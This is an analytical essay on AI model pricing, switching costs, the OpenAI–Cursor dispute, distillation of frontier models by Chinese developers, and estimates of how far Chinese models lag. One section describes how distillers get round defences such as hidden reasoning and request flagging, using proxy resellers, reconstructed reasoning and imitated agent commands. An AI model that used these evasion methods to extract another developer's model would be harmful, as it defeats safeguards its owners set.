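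Recent list prices, however, suggest that competition between close substitutes makes them cheaper. In August 2026, according to the newsletter The Signal, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same on the Intelligence Index, but Grok cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Sol cost $5 and $30. By 1 December the newer GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Sol was no longer OpenAI's top line by then, which explains some of the cut. Anthropic, which had the leading model, cut its price much less, from $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Customers do seem to pay a premium for the best model, as Morningstar claims, but the premium applies only while the model is best and only to customers who need it.

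It is also unclear whether lower prices increase revenue. Morningstar points out that token volumes have grown by a much larger multiple than prices have fallen. But Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above one. If it is 1.1, a 10% price cut raises usage by about 12% and spending by only about 1%. They compare day-to-day prices at different hosts of the same model, so their estimate leaves out new products that become worthwhile only after a large price drop. Most of the growth in volume may come from better models and new uses, which a price war doesn't create.

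### What makes leaving expensive

Changing the model behind a piece of software is fairly easy, and AI developers regularly force their customers to do it. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice. TecAdmin advises that most programs need only a new model name, though some settings have changed. Versions that customers fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) stop working on the same day. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens instead of $2. Customers who have to test a replacement can test rivals' models too, so each shutdown gives competitors a chance to win them over.

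Coding agents are harder to replace because customers build up material around the model. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows. Some of this is plain text that a programmer can copy in minutes. Workflows that rely on one product's way of running agents take longer to rebuild, and the new agent may follow the same instructions differently.

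Stored context also makes it expensive to alternate between suppliers during a task. An agent re-reads its whole working history at every step, and developers charge less for text their servers have already processed and cached. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, or $0.10 if they are cached. For an agent with 200,000 tokens of history, each step costs 40 cents of input without the cache and 2 cents with it. Over 100 steps, that is $40 against about $2.40. A competitor's server has no copy of the history, so a customer loses the discount when it moves. A single move costs only 40 cents, but a system that picks a new supplier at every step loses the discount every time. The cache therefore gives customers a reason to finish a job with one supplier, but little reason to stay for years.

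Workplace integrations make it harder for a team to change coding tools. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) describes how the renamed Cursor connects to Slack, GitHub, Linear and Jira, which many software teams use to talk, store code and track work. Engineers, designers and product managers can share projects in which their agents work from the same plans and documents. One programmer can try another tool in an afternoon, but a team using shared projects has to move together, and its employer may also have to check again who can see the company's code.

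Contracts make switching harder when customers have already promised to spend money with a cloud provider. Suppose a company has agreed to spend $10 million a year and is going to fall $1 million short. It owes the $1 million anyway, so if the provider counts AI models towards the commitment, the company can use $1 million worth of them at no extra cost. Models from a developer outside the provider's catalogue would cost extra. Anthropic sells through all three of the largest clouds, which protects it from this problem, but it pays partner fees.

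No public dataset measures how much harder these ties make it for customers to leave. Narayanan and Kapur expect the ties to grow, and worry that developers will solve their profit problem by limiting customers' choice. If they are right, switching rates from 2025 are a poor guide to how easily customers could leave in a few years.

### Google and Microsoft start with the customers

Google and Microsoft already sell the software that much office work is done in, so they can add AI to a product that customers don't plan to leave. In January 2025 Google included its Gemini assistant in the business versions of Workspace, its package of email, documents and spreadsheets, and raised the price of the standard plan from $12 to $14 per user a month. Gemini had previously been a $20 add-on. A competitor selling its own assistant to a Workspace customer now has to persuade that customer to pay for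 a second one.

Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants inside Word, Excel, Teams and GitHub, but often uses other companies' models to run them. It relied on OpenAI at first, then added Anthropic's models to its office assistant in 2025. Grok 4.6 was available in GitHub Copilot two days after its release, according to The Signal. Customers who are tied to Microsoft's software aren't tied to any developer's model, so the difficulty of switching protects Microsoft, which can make the developers compete for its business.

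Anthropic has won more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, even though Google should have the strongest position because it owns both the product, Workspace, and the model. Bundled assistants probably do best at everyday tasks where an adequate model is enough. A business that spends heavily on programming has more reason to pay separately for a better model.

### OpenAI and Cursor

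Cursor let its customers choose among several developers' models, so it was a useful test of what happens when one supplier withdraws. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and the proposed date gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also said that Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before then.

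OpenAI said it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that the admission concerned distillation. A developer that sells its model through a competitor's product risks the competitor collecting the model's answers and training on them.

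Losing OpenAI's models posed little immediate threat to Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, although Popular AI noted that a personal account would not restore every feature. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The 5% figure suggests that most of Cursor's users had little need of OpenAI, although Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, and a share of traffic doesn't show how many customers would have left over it.

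The cutoff never took effect. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams and stronger protections on how customers and SpaceX may use its models and their output. The deal covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

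OpenAI has not explained why it was firm in August and accommodating in December. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. No evidence confirms either. The timing fits the revenue explanation, since OpenAI's sales had been flat for two months, but the two companies may also have needed time to agree on safeguards against distillation.

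## Can a developer with a tenth of the compute stay near the frontier?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways a developer with few chips might keep up: inventing better training methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models.

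Any of these can make a developer's compute go further, but a new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. So Epoch AI asks whether each route helps compute-poor developers much more than compute-rich ones.

### Inventing better methods

Developers with few chips have a strong reason to economise. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with its group's average. Small training runs also reduce the money lost when a risky design fails.

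But a developer has to run experiments to find out whether a method works, and large experiments to find out whether it still works at scale. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute in bigger runs, so the Transformer most helped whoever trained the largest models.

Compute-rich developers can also pay their staff more. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at a leading conference. But most of those who go to American institutions stay there.

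Epoch AI concludes that this route probably favours developers with more compute, and notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those discoveries may not have needed much compute, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the two companies also had more money and researchers than most.

### Copying the leaders' methods

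Methods spread when researchers change jobs, talk to friends or work backwards from what a company has published. Learning that something is possible also helps, because others then put serious effort into it. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. It scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

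Copying takes time, however. A follower that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Leading developers also copy others. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement. Leaders read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers move from universities and smaller developers to the richest companies as well as away from them.

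Companies gain from each other's research, but the effect doesn't look large enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%, though market value is a poor stand-in for training efficiency. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for experiments.

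Followers can save money by waiting to buy training material. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and RL environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes two hypothetical developers, identical except that one waits and buys the same material for a tenth of the price. The leader can't do this, because nobody ahead of it has paid the high price. However, the follower only reaches the point where the leader was a few months earlier.

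### Training on the leaders' answers

Distillation passes Epoch AI's test more clearly than the other routes, because a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from. Leaders distil their own large models into smaller ones, but they must train the large models first. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now use more than half of their computing for RL and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A developer using distillation can gain some of the resulting skills by training on another model's answers and, where it can record it, the model's reasoning.

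The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples generated by its own R1 model. The table gives their size in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
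| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student is about 25 times smaller than R1 and still solves 84% of the MATH problems. On GPQA it scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. Even the largest student, which is nearly R1's size by this measure, scores 9 points below R1 on GPQA. Distillation evidently transfers narrow skills to a small model far better than broad knowledge.

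The compute savings from distillation depend on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, but at least hundreds of times less for MATH. Epoch therefore looks for cases where a model kept most of its abilities across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests that need heavy factual recall.

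Based on these cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation saved a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. The guess is weak, as Epoch AI says, because one example measures tokens, another measures parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in ordinary use. A model that has to act in many different environments normally needs practice of its own, so a follower still has to build environments and pay for RL.

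### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about programming agents. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, OpenAI reported similar campaigns against its own models. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba had collected over 151 million of them.

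Such a campaign is cheap compared with training. If MiniMax obtained 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, that is 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $4 million, roughly 3% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange is an outside estimate, and much of the text was probably input, which costs less than output.

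The counts are Anthropic's own, and the company wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, so it has an interest in large numbers. Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts or how much of the material went into training. Other clues are ambiguous. Denain and Wu mention a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Some researchers compare models' characteristic words and phrases to work out which model learned from which. That method suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Google's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight it deserves.

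China's embassy called the claims about Moonshot, which also concerned restricted chips, "entirely unfounded", according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to hold China back. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. A White House memo also accepts distillation as legitimate in general, but objects to the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities in bulk, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.

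American developers learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim by the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so developers can use the model without proxy accounts.

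Chinese companies don't all need distillation equally. The newsletter Interconnected argued that independent developers distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their sister businesses. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba counts against that view, but ByteDance fits it better. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while another paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead.

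### Hidden reasoning, blocked accounts and withheld models

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, because a distiller learns more from the steps than from the final answer. They also use software that flags suspicious requests. Anthropic charges for distillation requests even when Claude recognises and refuses them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

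Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and ChinaTalk describes several. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. In programming, an agent's commands remain visible because they run on the customer's computer. A distiller can imitate those commands, run tests to see which code works, and use the results for its own RL. Programming is also where Chinese developers are closest to American ones.

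Blocking customers might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. At the third-quarter rate, that would be $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year. Toner (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate that some defences could hurt American companies' competitiveness or divert effort from other threats, such as break-ins and insiders who steal training secrets. She recommended measures that also help against those threats, such as sharing intelligence about attacks.

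A developer can also prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private. But restricting Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly protects its cybersecurity and biology skills, because anyone can buy its less restricted twin, Fable 5.2. Delaying the release of the whole model would protect more. ChinaTalk reasons that if American developers held each model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would lose six months of new material to learn from, so the true gap might not shrink. The American developers would forgo sales of each new model during the delay.

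### How many months behind

A lag in months normally measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking lag with a forward-looking one, which is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If the follower's progress slows, for example because it loses access to chips, the forward-looking lag will be longer than the backward-looking one.

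The table lists backward-looking estimates. The first four rows come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* presents its recent findings. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports AISI's estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the joint American and British government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The last two rows come from Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, as reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

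| Measure | Who trails | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | open-weight models | 4 months |
| Capabilities Index, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | open-weight models | about 7 months |
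| AISI, mid-2026 | leading Chinese open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| American and British government test | Kimi K3, in cybersecurity | about 6 months |
| Public benchmarks, before June 2026 | Chinese models | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, before June 2026 | Chinese models | 8–10 months |

The four-month figure uses a generous rule for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI simulates the uncertainty in both models' scores and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulations. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag would be six months, according to *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, so new figures may differ slightly.

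The gap between results on public and private benchmarks matters more. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers, perhaps unintentionally, prepare their models for the published tests. An American government study in May found a gap similar to the one on his private benchmark. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but the government's results contradicted this.

Votes on Arena are a poor measure of the lag. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. That is 39 points, but the percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing any prediction. The gap was also 39 points in late November, which means voters would prefer the leader about as often as they preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller mini version.

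The estimates also disagree on the trend. AISI's estimate of the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and then fell, while Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose from three months in late 2025 to four. The newest evidence suggests a wider gap. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on the Intelligence Index (65 to 47), compared with a 12-point gap between the best closed and open-weight entries in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimate that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and developers defend against distillation. Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

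All of these figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag, a personal estimate, because it believes American developers often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers release theirs quickly.

### Where the 13-month estimate comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on the historical relationship between compute and capability, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

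Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months means 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate the 6.5 recovered months are worth two doublings, or four times as much compute, which is how 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also puts it. The lag for any gap in compute follows:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 10.8 months without distillation. If distillation were equivalent to having four times as much compute, the leader's effective advantage would shrink to 2.5 times and the lag to about 4.3 months.

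The rate implies that effective compute, counting both more chips and better algorithms, grows about 13-fold a year. That is plausible because training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, and if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, as they did in image recognition, the combined growth would be 12.5-fold.

The 16-fold ratio is more doubtful. ChinaTalk describes it as the compute available to the leading developers, 80,000 Hours as the two countries' computing power, and Live Trading News as an advantage in training compute. Live Trading News also cites Epoch AI figures that put nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and just over 14% in China, a ratio of about five. With a fivefold gap, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 months, which is close to the lag Epoch AI measures and leaves almost no difference for distillation to explain.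 A ratio for the leading developers is more relevant, since most countries use many chips for other things, but the answer depends heavily on getting that ratio right.

IFP's result also fits the observed lag of about seven months, but that doesn't show that distillation was responsible. Cheaper datasets, copied ideas and Chinese developers' own efficiency could have recovered some of the 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks those other forms of copying come on top of distillation. But if American developers' unreleased models make the true lag nine months, all forms of catching up together account for only four of the 13 months, unless the 13-month figure also leaves out unreleased models.

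Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimated that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States and its allies stop distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The lower end matches IFP's figure. At IFP's rate, the upper end would require about 170 times China's compute.

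Compute gaps can also change. IFP estimates that China will have access to about 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later. Much of the increase would come from renting chips abroad, which Washington has begun to restrict. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about the longer run.

### Models that help to build their successors

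The calculation so far assumes that every developer gets the same value from an hour of computing. The leaders would get more if their own models sped up their research. In April, Epoch AI judged that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the September ratings. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes, since a company can produce far more code without finding better methods any sooner.

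Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something closer to research speed. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions and kept the best human result for each problem.

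The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches that result in half the time on the same chip. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

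Their other measure, the quality of the final result, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without the same acceleration. Both trends can hold because the multiplier for a model that beats the expert depends only on how quickly it matched the expert's score. Recent models reach expert results much sooner but don't get proportionally further.

The models also didn't come up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found that the best mostly combined published techniques. They found no component that was absent from the literature in any of those submissions, in some 1,600 further experiments from the strongest runs, or in the human experts' submissions. Skill at combining known techniques should help followers at least as much as leaders, since followers have more published work still to apply.

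The conditions were also easier than in real research, where a frontier experiment can occupy thousands of chips and researchers often have no reliable score to measure their progress by. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54.

Opus 5.5 is on sale, so a developer with little compute can, if it has access, use it as a research assistant too, for an average of $282 an attempt, including the chip. Leading developers have an advantage if they keep better models to themselves. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a developer using a model two months ahead of anything its rivals can buy gets about 1.6 times as much out of each experiment as they do. This assumes that results from one chip carry over to large-scale research, and the advantage stays at 1.6 times for as long as the lead stays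 at two months.

Compute-rich developers could also let their models think for longer. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. This raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more, but the 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, the frontier should be moving faster. The growth rate of the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index did rise by about 90% in 2024, which Epoch AI roughly links to the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of RL. The pace has been fairly steady since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 16 points a year. A sustained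 doubling would have brought the pace to 28 or more. However, Anthropic's automation figure rose mostly during the spring and summer of 2026, and the models that this work helped produce may not all have reached the public yet.
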